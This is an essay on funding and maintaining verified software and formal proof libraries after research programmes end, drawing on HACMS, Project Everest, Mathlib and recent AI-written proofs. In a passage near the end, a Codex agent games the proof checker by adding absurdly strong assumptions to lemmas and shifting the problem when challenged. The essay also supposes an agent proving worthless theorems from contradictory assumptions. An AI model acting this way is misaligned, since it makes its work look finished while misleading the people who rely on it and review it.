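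A steward could instead sell work specific to each buyer. It could publish the battery model and its proofs under an open licence, then charge a hospital for testing whether its own cells meet the assumptions and for warning it when they no longer do. The pumping station in the mountains couldn't use that report, because its cells are different and much colder. AbsInt, through its support contracts, and Proofcraft already sell work of this kind. Their customers pay for what they need, though, so the steward would have to add a charge to each bill to maintain the shared model. If it charged 20 customers £25,000 a year each and kept a fifth for upkeep, it could pay for one reviewer.

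ARIA's tools are already open source, so the choice between these approaches remains only for the models. The teams that built the models may own the rights to them. Before the programme ends, ARIA could ask those teams to agree on a common licence and on who may grant exceptions to it, which would be much easier while they still have contracts with ARIA.

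## What remains of verified software after a research programme ends

A common licence would allow somebody to take over ARIA's libraries when the programme ends in late 2027, but it wouldn't make anybody responsible for maintaining them. Earlier programmes for verified software faced the same problem. Some of what they produced now runs in web browsers and data centres, and some has had no new release for years.

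### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to build vehicles that remote attackers couldn't hijack. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reported during the programme that HACMS would cost $50m to $80m over four and a half years and that more than 100 people were working on it.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the attack that began the programme. DARPA gave a "Red Team" of professional hackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and all their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could cut a flying quadcopter off from its operator and steer it themselves.

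The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. Galois, an American company, designed Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and a companion language called Tower for connecting tasks. The Australian team that built seL4 wrote a second small operating system, eChronos. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built AGREE and Resolute, tools for checking the design of a whole system. After 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers had proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would ignore any message from a sender without the right credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks to attack it and could not break in.

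In a second, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to separate the quadcopter's critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera, and gave the Red Team full control of Linux. The attackers destroyed the camera software but could not reach anything else. The approach also worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry pilots. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), the Red Team attacked it in flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in its performance.

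In the last phase of HACMS, researchers looked for military users. They studied ground robots, self-driving transport vehicles, ships' control systems, weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS tools might help, and some included a prototype, but the reports didn't oblige anyone to maintain tools such as Ivory. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs, which would force contractors to learn the tools.

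The latest release of Galois' *ivory* in the main index of Haskell packages dates from 5 April 2019. Its page still lists two Galois email addresses for the maintainers and shows 22 downloads in 30 days. Ivory requires a version of one supporting library older than 0.3, so people with current tools will probably have to modify it to use it. An outside group has modified it in a separate copy, DistRap's *ivory*, but plans no releases to the package index.

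In August 2021, more than two years after that last release, DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference, where attackers failed again, as Heiser told the seL4 community. Unlike a demonstration, which can keep working for years if nobody changes its software, a library has to work with other people's new tools.

Other parts of HACMS did better. Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, took AGREE and Resolute into a later DARPA programme on designing secure systems. DARPA is also paying for research on reducing the work of repairing proofs. In its case study *HACMS*, DARPA writes that the tools are public and have moved into parts of government and industry, but it doesn't name anyone who maintains them. The best-known survivor, seL4, was older than the programme. Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS.

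### How HACL* got into Firefox, Linux and Python

In 2016, Microsoft Research and partners at Inria and Carnegie Mellon University began Project Everest to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. Microsoft paid for much of it, so it was only partly a public programme. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026) don't give the cost in *Project Everest*. The team planned for five years, and by 2021 they had begun to move on to other subjects.

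The project's most widely used product is HACL*, a library of cryptographic algorithms. Researchers write the algorithms and their proofs in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and a compiler turns the result into C. About 245,000 lines of source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

The team worked to make the C look handwritten, with comments and conventional formatting. Programmers who knew nothing about proofs could then review it like any other code and maintain it if the researchers were no longer available. They could also copy just the few files for the algorithms they wanted instead of installing the whole library.

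Mozilla was the first big user. It worked with the researchers to bring HACL* into the security library inside Firefox, and some of the researchers interned at Mozilla. That library now includes about 17 algorithms from HACL*. Jason Donenfeld, who created the WireGuard VPN, put another of Everest's implementations into the Linux kernel.

Python's developers turned to HACL* after someone found a security flaw in 2022. Their first change, *gh-99108*, replaced two of Python's built-in hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, with verified versions. These were also faster, which must have made the decision easier.

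Under Python's maintenance instructions, a copy of which is in Chromium, a script fetches the HACL* files and records their exact version. Nobody may edit the files by hand, and anyone who needs a serious change must work with the HACL* developers. Python adopted a newer version in May 2025, about four years after the Everest team had started to disperse.

The upkeep of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, still depends on a small research group. In the readme file, Project Everest warns that the repository is the library's "research home" and directs production users to packages from Cryspen, a company co-founded by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of the project's researchers. The last entry in the news log for Cryspen's *HACL Packages* is from June 2023, though Cryspen cautions that the log isn't authoritative. RIOT, an operating system for small devices, links its HACL* package to an archived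 copy.

If the research group stopped work, Python's developers could fix the C code by hand. The proofs would not cover their changes, but Python would still have a working hash function. A hospital that edited its battery model by hand would lose the guarantee that was its reason for wanting the model.

The readme also discourages citing the original 2017 paper on HACL*, because none of the code it describes exists any more. The library lasted because people kept rewriting it, and a grant to preserve the 2017 version would not have paid for that work.

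### DeepSpec and Verisoft

In 2016 the US National Science Foundation began a five-year, $10m project called DeepSpec at Princeton, Yale, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. The researchers wanted to connect verified components so that their proofs would fit together. *The Science of Deep Specification* (2016) describes three that already existed: CompCert, an operating-system core from Yale called CertiKOS, and Verifiable C, part of Princeton's Verified Software Toolchain. DeepSpec appears to have ended, since its website now describes it in the past tense, so each component depends on its own developers. CompCert can rely on AbsInt and its customers. University researchers have continued to release the Princeton toolchain because they use it in new research.

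Germany's research ministry started Verisoft in July 2003. According to DFKI's *Verisoft*, the organisers planned eight years of work, and the ministry at first approved four. The University of Freiburg's *Verisoft XT* describes a three-year project with similar aims that the ministry paid for later. Neither page gives the cost. CISPA's *Verisoft* lists BMW, Infineon, T-Systems and AbsInt among the first project's industrial partners.

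Simpl, a small language for describing C-like programs in Isabelle, is one of Verisoft's less conspicuous products, and it has lasted well. Norbert Schirmer developed it as a doctoral student in Munich. The seL4 team translated its C code into Simpl to prove properties of that code. Simpl has been in the Archive of Formal Proofs since 2008, so Isabelle's developers keep it working.

### What the survivors had in common

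| Outcome | Product and programme | Latest known upkeep | Maintainers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In widely used software | HACL* (Everest) | Python took a new version in May 2025; follows the development version of F* | Researchers from the project | Firefox, Linux, Python |
| In widely used software | EverParse (Everest) | In service in 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Carried on by a company | CompCert (DeepSpec) | September 2025; Rocq 8.15 to 9.0 | Inria and AbsInt | Makers of safety-critical equipment |
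| Kept alive by academics | Verified Software Toolchain (DeepSpec) | New versions since the grant ended | University researchers | Other researchers |
| Kept alive by academics | Simpl (Verisoft) | Works with the current Isabelle | Its authors and Isabelle's developers | seL4's proofs |
| Close to abandoned | Ivory (HACMS) | Release in April 2019 | Galois in name; a separate copy elsewhere | 11 other Haskell packages |

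Permissive licensing doesn't explain the differences. CompCert is much better maintained than Ivory, even though its free licence forbids commercial use and Ivory's allows it. A licence matters once somebody wants to continue the work, and few people wanted to continue Ivory.

Users who depend on a product seem to matter much more. EverParse generates verified code for reading incoming data, and since 2021 that code has checked the headers on every message that enters or leaves Azure's virtual networks. Microsoft would have to replace EverParse if nobody maintained it. Boeing, a large partner in HACMS, rewrote part of the helicopter's flight control with Ivory, but DARPA was paying for the work, so Boeing could stop using Ivory when the funding ended.

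Small components also spread more easily than large ones. Everest allows a fairly good comparison because the same team, with the same backer, also built a complete program for setting up secure connections. The researchers never finished its central proof, and although early versions of a Microsoft networking product used the unverified part, outside companies mostly adopted single algorithms. Ahman and colleagues conclude that large, monolithic systems take too much work to integrate and may still not do everything the old ones did. Even within the cryptographic library, outside users ignored a layer that picks the fastest algorithm for each processor, because most had their own.

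Cryptographic algorithms also have published standards that define exactly what they should compute, so Python could replace one implementation with another without its users noticing. World models lack such standards. Two teams' battery models may differ in what they count as usable energy, so a hospital that switched between them would have to check its safety case again.

It also helps if some of the original developers remain available. Everest's central proof stalled during the pandemic, when the F* team turned to getting EverParse into Windows. Outsiders seldom take over such work, because few people can do it. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. That number has surely grown, and AI can now write many proofs, but someone still has to understand what the old definitions were for.

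### The missing failures

The table probably makes the programmes look better than they were, because users write about a product that is part of Firefox, while an abandoned prototype may not even have a web page. DFKI's page on Verisoft lists the project's aims, its funder and two papers, but no software.

In 2017, before anyone knew what would become of them, Fisher and colleagues compared eight verified systems, including a file system, a web browser and CertiKOS, to show how much effort verification took. They described six as research prototypes. The other two, seL4 and CompCert, both have paying supporters today.

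In a larger study of research software, published in 2016, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting, computer scientists at the University of Arizona, examined 402 papers about computer systems whose results depended on code. Their team obtained and built the code within half an hour for about a third of the papers, and more effort raised the share to just under half. Most of the papers were only a year or two old when the team started, so the failures were due more to missing or badly packaged code than to age. Formal proofs can also break when their proof assistant changes, as many in Ilin's Lean archive did.

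Abandoned software can still be useful as research. The Everest team had written a security proof on paper for part of its unfinished program. Other researchers later used that proof, together with HACL* and F*, to complete a verified implementation called Bert13. Publishing unfinished work lets others build on it, but people who relied on the first version still have to switch to different software.

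### Paying for the handover

A programme could spend its last year getting its products into daily use. ARIA could pay a grid operator to assign one of its engineers to a model for six months, much as Everest's researchers worked inside Mozilla. If the operator wouldn't use the model even with free help, ARIA would learn this while it still had time to change or drop it.

A funder can join an existing steward at the start of a programme. Germany's state agency for cybersecurity research, Cyberagentur (2025), is spending about €42m over four years on a programme for verifiable computer systems, some of it on seL4. It joined the seL4 Foundation as the projects began. Its membership supports the people who will maintain the results, though it's too early to know whether it will continue after the four years. World-model libraries have no such steward, but general lemmas from ARIA's projects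 could go into Mathlib or Isabelle's archive, which already holds Simpl. The programme should then pay the reviewers at those libraries for the extra work.

ARIA could also test each handover before the money runs out. Someone outside the original team would install the current proof assistant, rebuild the library and make a realistic change, such as lowering the battery's minimum efficiency from 0.9 to 0.85. Two weeks' work would cost about £4,000 for each component, at a reviewer's rate of £100,000 a year. If the outsider couldn't do it, the original team could improve the documentation while it was still under contract.

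For components that still have too few users by then, a programme could set money aside at the start, as an FRO could. Had DARPA reserved 5% of the HACMS budget, it would have had $2.5m to $4m. That would have paid two people to work on Ivory and the other tools for roughly four to six years, at the $333,000 a year that Gerko's gift allows for each Lean engineer. The reserve should go only to components that pass the rebuilding test and have at least one outside user. The funder could repeat the test two years later and publish the results, including the failures.

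## Whether reviewing and maintaining a library counts in a career

Even if a funder pays for two maintainers, researchers may not want the jobs. Someone who spends a year reviewing other people's models and repairing proofs has little that a hiring committee will count, whereas building a new battery model in that time would have produced a paper.

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that most mathematicians have valued solving problems above building theories. Solving a famous 100-year-old problem almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. Designing a good definition is closer to building a theory, and checking somebody else's definition probably ranks lower still.

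### Which tasks show talent

Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that skilled programmers give their work away when the immediate and later benefits outweigh the time it takes. The immediate benefits include a salary, or fixing a bug that was holding up the programmer's own work. The later ones include job offers, easier access to investors and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole call the later benefits a "signaling incentive" because they all depend on showing other people what one can do.

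This incentive is stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result, and when the result reveals talent. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected it to be strong for operating systems and programming languages, whose natural audience is other programmers. They expected it to be weak for documentation, technical support and keeping new versions compatible with old ones, the last of which is a large part of a library maintainer's job.

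Bayes' rule shows how much a result can reveal. Suppose a hiring committee thinks half of the applicants are strong. If strong applicants succeed at a task with probability p and the others with probability q, then after a success the committee should believe that the applicant is strong with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Some invented figures show how much tasks can differ:

| Task | Strong applicants succeed (p) | Others succeed (q) | Belief after a success |
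|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model of how batteries age | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Spotting a wrong definition of "usable energy" | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Repairing proofs after an upgrade | 95% | 90% | 51% |

Nearly everyone who attempts repairs to a library finishes them, so a hiring or promotion committee would learn almost nothing about a candidate's ability from even a perfect record of repairs. Spotting a wrong definition during review is about as good a sign of ability as building a model, but the committee seldom hears about it because the error never reaches the library. Better records could therefore help reviewers' careers, while people who do repairs will mostly need a salary or a project of their own that depends on the library.

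Lerner and Tirole also pointed out that programmers want an audience, so they join projects they expect others to join. A project can fail to attract contributors just because everyone expects it to. This is a risk for a new library of world models, which would start with few contributors and hardly any users.

Some open-source developers say they contribute because programming is fun and they like being part of a team. Lerner and Tirole found this puzzling, since a commercial team can offer the same pleasures. They were probably too dismissive, because some of the unpaid hobbyists in Tidelift's 2024 survey did not want to be paid.

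### Who tidied up Mathlib

Mathlib's move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 is a reasonable test of the theory, because it produced both exciting and tedious work. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program translated as much as it could, and the community then ported about a million lines of code in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day. To save time, people left a note wherever they used a workaround. When they finished in the summer of 2023, Mathlib contained well over 5,000 of these notes.

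Pietro Monticone sorted and classified the notes in early 2024, but most remained until the first quarter of 2025. Although many volunteers did the port, Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin did most of the tidying, clearing more than two thirds of the notes that quarter. Baanen and Commelin both list the Lean FRO as an affiliation, so paid staff did much of this work. The delay helped in some ways, because improvements to Lean had made many of the workarounds unnecessary.

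Reviewing at Mathlib is less concentrated. The library had about 30 maintainers in 2025, most of whom also had teaching, administrative or supervision duties. It also has "reviewers", who rank below the maintainers and are contributors who have given useful reviews. A reviewer's approval alerts the maintainers, who then usually deal with the change sooner. Baanen and colleagues compare reviewers to a journal's referees and maintainers to its editors, and think the alert gives reviewers a small extra incentive to review. Reviewers had approved about one in three of the changes that maintainers merged in the previous year.

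A title such as "reviewer" may be worth more to a career than a long list of contributions. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues studied contributors to three Apache Software Foundation projects between 1998 and 2002. Contributing more did not raise people's wages, but those with a higher rank in the foundation earned 13% to 27% more, depending on the rank, after the researchers allowed for work and programming experience. Apache's members award ranks on merit, and they see a colleague's reviews and repairs more closely than an employer can. But the best-paid people may have had talents that employers would have noticed without the rank. The figures also come from the software industry, and a university committee may not know what a Mathlib reviewer does.

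When maintaining a library signals skill to employers, they can also hire its maintainers away. Larry Wall, who created the programming language Perl, joined a publisher and stopped writing Perl's code, though he still helped manage the project. By contrast, companies such as IBM hired many of Apache's contributors to keep working on Apache. Some maintainers will leave even if their work is recognized. In Tidelift's 2023 survey, maintainers who had quit a project or considered quitting mentioned loss of interest and burnout more often than low pay.

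### Turning upkeep into publications

The oldest way to make library work count in a career is to publish formal proofs as articles. Since 1990 the journal *Formalized Mathematics* has published contributions to the library of Mizar, a Polish proof assistant, as papers. The library now has 3.7 million lines, and Baanen and colleagues call it the oldest and perhaps the largest of its kind. But publication gave people a reason to write proofs, not to check them, and Mizar's developers made review mandatory only in 2006.

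Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has a similar imbalance. Authors can cite their entries as publications, and the archive grew by 113 entries in the 14 months to November 2026, or about ten a year for each of its ten editors. Neither the editors who review entries nor the developers who repair old ones become authors of those entries.

Maintainers can write papers about maintenance, such as *Growing Mathlib*, which credits individuals for work that would otherwise be hard to see. Yuyang Zhao, for example, reorganised the definitions of ordered algebraic structures, which made Mathlib compile 6% faster. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, which began in 2016, reviews programs and publishes short papers about them, so that the programs' authors have something to cite. But a maintainer can't write a paper about each routine repair, such as fixing proofs broken by an upgrade.

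Large physics experiments deal with this by basing authorship on membership in the collaboration. Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter by the mathematician Michael Harris, describes a 1988 policy from the team behind SLD, a particle detector at Stanford. Every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of every physics paper, and the engineers would also be authors of the first one. A library could publish a paper with each major release and list as authors everyone who had reviewed or repaired something for it. The library would need a broader rule than SLD's, which credited engineers for building the detector but not for keeping it running.

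Another option is to record contributions in more detail. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer science society that publishes many journals, prefers authors to acknowledge helpers with a standard list of roles called CRediT. Apache's website lists everyone who contributes, including people who only report a problem. Mathlib posts a weekly count of its known technical debt, meaning shortcuts that will need fixing later. Baanen and colleagues warn that people then concentrate on the debt the report measures and may neglect the rest. Counting reviews could do more damage, because if a committee rewarded the number of approvals, a reviewer could earn credit by approving the battery model without checking what "usable energy" meant.

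Rules for judging researchers have also changed. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which scientists and publishers launched in 2013, asks institutions to consider software and data as well as papers. British universities could submit software to the national research assessment in 2021, but they mostly submitted journal articles. Both rules cover things a researcher has produced, so a reviewer who keeps a bad model out of a library has nothing to submit.

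### Posts, prizes and payment

Some universities have created a separate career for people who write research software. British researchers coined the title "research software engineer" in 2012, and many universities now employ groups of them. This changed hiring, because the posts don't require a publication record. But the groups usually charge their time to research grants, so the engineers work on whichever projects pay for them, and a shared library needs its own funder before they can be hired to work on it.

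Prizes come too late to help most maintainers. The ACM gave its Software System Award to Coq for 2013, CompCert for 2021 and seL4 for 2022. CSIRO had dropped the seL4 team the year before its award. Such prizes go to influential systems and the people who built them, so someone who spends years repairing other people's proofs is unlikely to win one.

Payment has the best evidence behind it. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at an economics journal (*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, 2014). They gave some referees six weeks to write a report and others four. They offered a third group $100 for meeting the four-week deadline, and told a fourth that the journal would publish how long each referee took. Shorter deadlines and cash both made referees considerably faster. After the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were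 no slower than those given only the four-week deadline. Publishing the times had a smaller effect, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who cared less about the money.

These measures had little effect on how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were. A steward could therefore use small payments to speed up its existing reviewers, but it would probably need to pay salaries to recruit more. The Mathlib Initiative does this by assigning paid mathematicians to the review queue.

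### Who signs a proof written by AI

All of these remedies assume that the person named on a proof did the work. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that 25% did by August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of papers disclosed an AI contribution by late November.

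Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) say in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. They worry that AI will disrupt hiring, funding and recognition, and that students and early-career mathematicians will suffer most. More than 4,400 people had signed the declaration by late November, and the International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative have endorsed it.

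According to the same Quanta article, the AI company OpenAI signs papers in its own name, while its competitor Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. OpenAI defended its approach in August when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In a passage that Harris reproduces in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the company argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result was obtained. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and accepted responsibility for their correctness.

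Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, replied that the ACM requires each author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. OpenAI would have to find such people to publish in an ACM journal. One of Harris's readers suggested changing the rule so that an AI could be a co-author while the humans took full responsibility. Another thought that whoever takes credit for a paper should also take the blame.

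OpenAI seems right that a person who typed one prompt shouldn't get credit for the proof, and the ACM is right that somebody has to be responsible for it. A library could satisfy both by recording separately which system wrote a proof and which person vouches for the definitions. That may be enough for researchers outside the AI companies. A post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two computer scientists, argues that a model becomes a tool once its developer releases it, so researchers should disclose what the model did but don't need to list its maker as an author.

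Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly but not the results behind those. As AI adds more layers of proofs on top of human work, fewer papers will cite the people who wrote a library's older proofs. A formal library could correct some of this, because software can trace every lemma that a proof depends on, but reviewers would still get no credit. Contributors may also resent how companies use their work. Sloman reports in Scientific American the complaint that mathematicians who never meant to help develop AI are having their work used for it without their consent.

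### Paying and publishing for good judgement

Avigad (2026) wrote in March, in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, that AI can already prove research-level theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November Anthropic and OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other. When most applicants can get a theorem from an AI system, a committee learns little about an applicant from a theorem. If p and q for proving a theorem rise to 95% and 90%, a new theorem becomes as weak a signal as a repair, at 51%.

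Judging definitions could stay valuable for longer. Alper and colleagues note that the hard part of assessing a formal proof is translating between the concepts in the computer's version and the ones people have in mind. AI will probably catch many simpler mistakes, such as entering minutes where the model expects hours. It will have more trouble telling whether a particular hospital's cells behave like the ones measured in a laboratory.

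A steward could make this skill visible by planting 20 known errors in a set of practice models and recording how many each reviewer finds. On the invented figures, a strong reviewer would find about 16 and a weaker one about six. An employer could understand that score without knowing anything about proof assistants, which matters because the engineers who review battery models will mostly want jobs in engineering. But somebody would have to keep writing new errors, and reviewers would spend scarce hours on models nobody uses.

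Careful evaluation of existing data can also become a respected kind of publication. The *Journal of Physical and Chemical Reference Data*, which the US standards bureau and two scientific societies started in 1972, publishes critical evaluations of other people's measurements. In 1996 Roland Span and Wolfgang Wagner published an equation there for the properties of carbon dioxide, based on a review of the existing data, and other researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times. A battery specialist could publish an evaluation of the 0.9 efficiency figure in the same way. But a specialist who rechecks the figure three years later and finds it unchanged will have trouble publishing the result, so the steward will have to pay for that work.

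## AI-written contributions and the shortage of reviewers

AI systems can now write formal proofs much faster than people can review them, and a proof assistant checks only part of what a reviewer has to judge. The specialist a steward pays to recheck the efficiency figure will probably also have many AI-written contributions to read.

### What the kernel accepts

Suppose an AI agent submits a model of battery charging with 40 theorems, and the kernel accepts every one. The theorems could still all be worthless if the agent assumed in one place that the efficiency is at least 0.9 and in another that it is below 0.85. No battery meets both conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could prove from these assumptions that the battery never runs down.

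Most faults are more mundane. The agent may have proved a result for a 50-kilowatt battery when the same argument works for any size, so the next user has to prove it again for a different battery. It may have defined stored energy as a percentage when the library already has a definition in kilowatt-hours, and theorems about one won't apply to the other until somebody connects the two definitions. The proofs may also be hard to repair. PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-written proofs, lists warning signs such as long runs of steps that each state an intermediate fact.

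In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users in February what would go wrong if AI systems wrote and maintained their own copy of Mathlib. Buzzard, a mathematician who leads an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, expected the proofs to be ten times as long as an expert's. Joseph Myers suspected that this factor would apply at every level, because each proof would also rely on ten times as many lemmas as it needed. Over three levels, the factors would multiply to 1,000.

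Another user, Shreyas Srinivas, had tried to formalise a well-known theorem about computers that can't reach agreement over a network, using OpenAI's Codex agent. The definitions went smoothly. When the proofs got hard, the agent added very strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved the problem higher up or changed the definitions. Codex was running an older model, GPT-5.2, and newer ones are much better at finding real proofs. But a kernel would still accept a theorem with an absurdly strong assumption, whichever model wrote it.

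### Three hundred changes in a queue

Mathlib relies on people to catch such faults. When the Mathlib Initiative planned its first year, which began in October 2025, about 300 pull requests were waiting for review and the median wait was around two weeks. Just under 2,000 were open in September 2025, but most weren't ready for review, for example because contributors still had to respond to comments.

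A result from queueing theory, Little's law, connects these figures. If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking over time, then

$$\text{backlog} = \text{arrival rate} \times \text{average wait}.$$

A backlog of 300 and a wait of two weeks imply that about 150 changes join the queue each week. This is approximate because Little's law uses the average wait, which a few very slow reviews can push well above the median. An average of three weeks would mean 100 arrivals a week. The same pull request can also join the queue several times. Still, the estimate seems about the right size. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MATHLIBPR*, counted 33,444 closed pull requests in Mathlib's current repository by 5 April 2026. If nearly all of them were opened after the move to Lean 4 got under way in 2022, contributors and maintainers have closed roughly 180 a week.

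If arrivals doubled to 300 a week and reviewers still handled only 150, the backlog would grow by 150 a week. After ten weeks it would reach 1,800, and a change submitted then would wait 12 weeks for its turn. If reviewers doubled their pace too, the backlog would settle at 600 and the wait would stay at two weeks.

The initiative aimed to answer 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026. A round begins when a contributor submits a change or finishes responding to comments, and ends with a reviewer's next response. The initiative promised quarterly progress reports but doesn't appear to have published whether it met the target. The Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* shows that on 13 May, four months before the deadline, a 25-line addition about graphs had been waiting for 39 days and a longer proof about counting partitions for 36. Only an automated program had commented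 on them. Both were among the oldest changes on the list, and the target allows one round in ten to take longer than a week, so the initiative could still have met it.

When 150 changes arrive each week, an average wait of one week means a backlog of 150. The initiative's paid reviewers could reduce the backlog to that level by clearing 150 more changes than arrive, which they would need to do only once. A permanent increase in arrivals would take much more work, because somebody would have to review the extra changes every week from then on.

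### Six hundred pages a day

Recent projects give good reason to expect such an increase. In February, Buzzard's project still lacked many results about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. A month later, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, so the agents formalised an average of about 625 pages a day.

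A reader can believe Fermat's Last Theorem without reading all this. It takes only minutes to check the formal statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, and the kernel checks the proof, provided it has no soundness bug. But someone who wants to reuse the agents' work on elliptic curves has to check its definitions too. People would use most definitions in a library of world models directly, so reviewers could rarely skip checking them.

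Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with AI*, describes an Isabelle experiment in which AI turned 39 sections of topology, with 76 definitions and 109 theorems, into 78,277 lines containing 182 definitions and 693 proved statements. The AI produced about 4,100 lines a day over 19 active days, while Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has grown by an average of fewer than 700 lines a day since 2004. Reviewing the experiment's 182 definitions at half an hour each would take one person 91 hours, or more than two working weeks.

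Individual projects can be even larger. The biggest in the Lean Pool archive is an AI-written proof about how equations for moving fluids can break down. By Ilin's count, it has 641,073 lines, more than a quarter as many as Mathlib.

### Can AI review the changes?

AI that can write changes might also be able to review them. Xie and colleagues tested this on 15,895 versions of proposed changes from Mathlib's history, all of which had passed the automatic build checks. Maintainers accepted 11,409 of these versions. The other 4,486 were later revised by their contributors or never accepted. The AI systems had to tell the two groups apart without seeing reviewers' comments.

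Codex, running GPT-5.4, did best. Xie and colleagues gave it 500 changes from each group, along with Mathlib's guidelines, reports from automatic style checks and each contributor's description. It recognised 92% of the changes that were ready but only 12% of those that weren't. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Codex's verdict | Ready | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 460 | 415 |
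| Reject | 23 | 60 |
| Unsure or unusable | 17 | 25 |

Of the 875 changes that Codex approved, 53% were ready, hardly better than the 50% expected from picking at random. Its rejections were more informative, since 72% were right. A maintainer could review the rejected changes last, but this would postpone only 8% of the queue, including 23 changes that were ready.

The other systems did worse. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a usable answer for only 56% of the changes, often because it ran out of time. The researchers tested four smaller models on the whole collection. Qwen correctly identified none of the unready changes. Goedel and Kimina, both trained to write Lean proofs, mostly failed to produce a review in the required format, with Goedel writing essays and Kimina writing more Lean code. DeepSeek also scored an early version and the accepted version of the same change,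 and it gave the accepted one the higher score 51% of the time.

The test may have been unfairly hard on the systems. A version counted as unready even if the contributor later made only a small revision, and some contributors abandon good work. Xie and colleagues did not give Mathlib's own experts the same task, so nobody knows how well a person would do without the discussion. Both agents also ran on models that their makers have since replaced. Current models probably do better, but the results for Goedel and Kimina suggest that a model can be good at writing proofs without being good at judging them.

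### Rules for contributors

Mathlib has tried to limit what reaches its reviewers. In a policy proposal, Rothgang (2025) suggested that contributors disclose their use of AI, because people and AI make different mistakes and a reviewer should know which to look for. One user objected that only quality matters, and that nobody asks contributors whether a friend helped. Another warned that contributors would hide their use of AI if reviewers held it against them.

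The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* now requires contributors to say which AI tools they used and how, and to understand and vouch for everything the AI wrote. The guide warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards, and that a contributor who won't learn Lean takes up more of the maintainers' effort than the contribution is worth. Good contributors who follow the rules can still wait a long time for review. One used Claude Code for some proofs about polygons, edited all of them and disclosed this. By May the change had 30 comments and had spent 78 days in review.

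The Archive of Formal Proofs has no rule about AI on its submission page. Authors must maintain their entries, which may put off people who generate proofs they don't understand. But an author who has an agent to do the repairs could maintain an entry with fairly little effort, and the editors would still have to review it.

Other open-source projects have similar problems. webpack, a tool for building websites, requires a person to stay involved in every contribution. Its *Governance ai policy* calls AI output that nobody checked before submission an "extractive contribution", because it takes unpaid design and review work from the maintainers. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, gives its maintainers a standard request to paste under changes that break its AI rules, asking the contributor to explain why the change is valuable enough to review. This divides the work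 sensibly, because writing a good answer takes much longer than the few seconds needed to paste the request.

These rules depend on a person who can answer for the contribution. In February, Huschenbeth (2026) reported in *Autonomous Agents* that an AI agent had begun posting on its own to Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly unsolved problems written in Lean. An agent can easily state that it understands its own code.

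### Libraries without human reviewers

Some of Lean's developers would rather give AI its own library. In late 2025, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted a plan for one called "merely true", which thequantummilkman quotes in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. A program would merge any change that passed the automatic checks, without human review. Contributors would need an identifiable owner, such as a researcher or a company, and could rewrite or delete each other's work. With each new version of Lean, the maintainers would save a copy of the library and then delete any files that no longer worked, hoping that somebody's agents would restore them.

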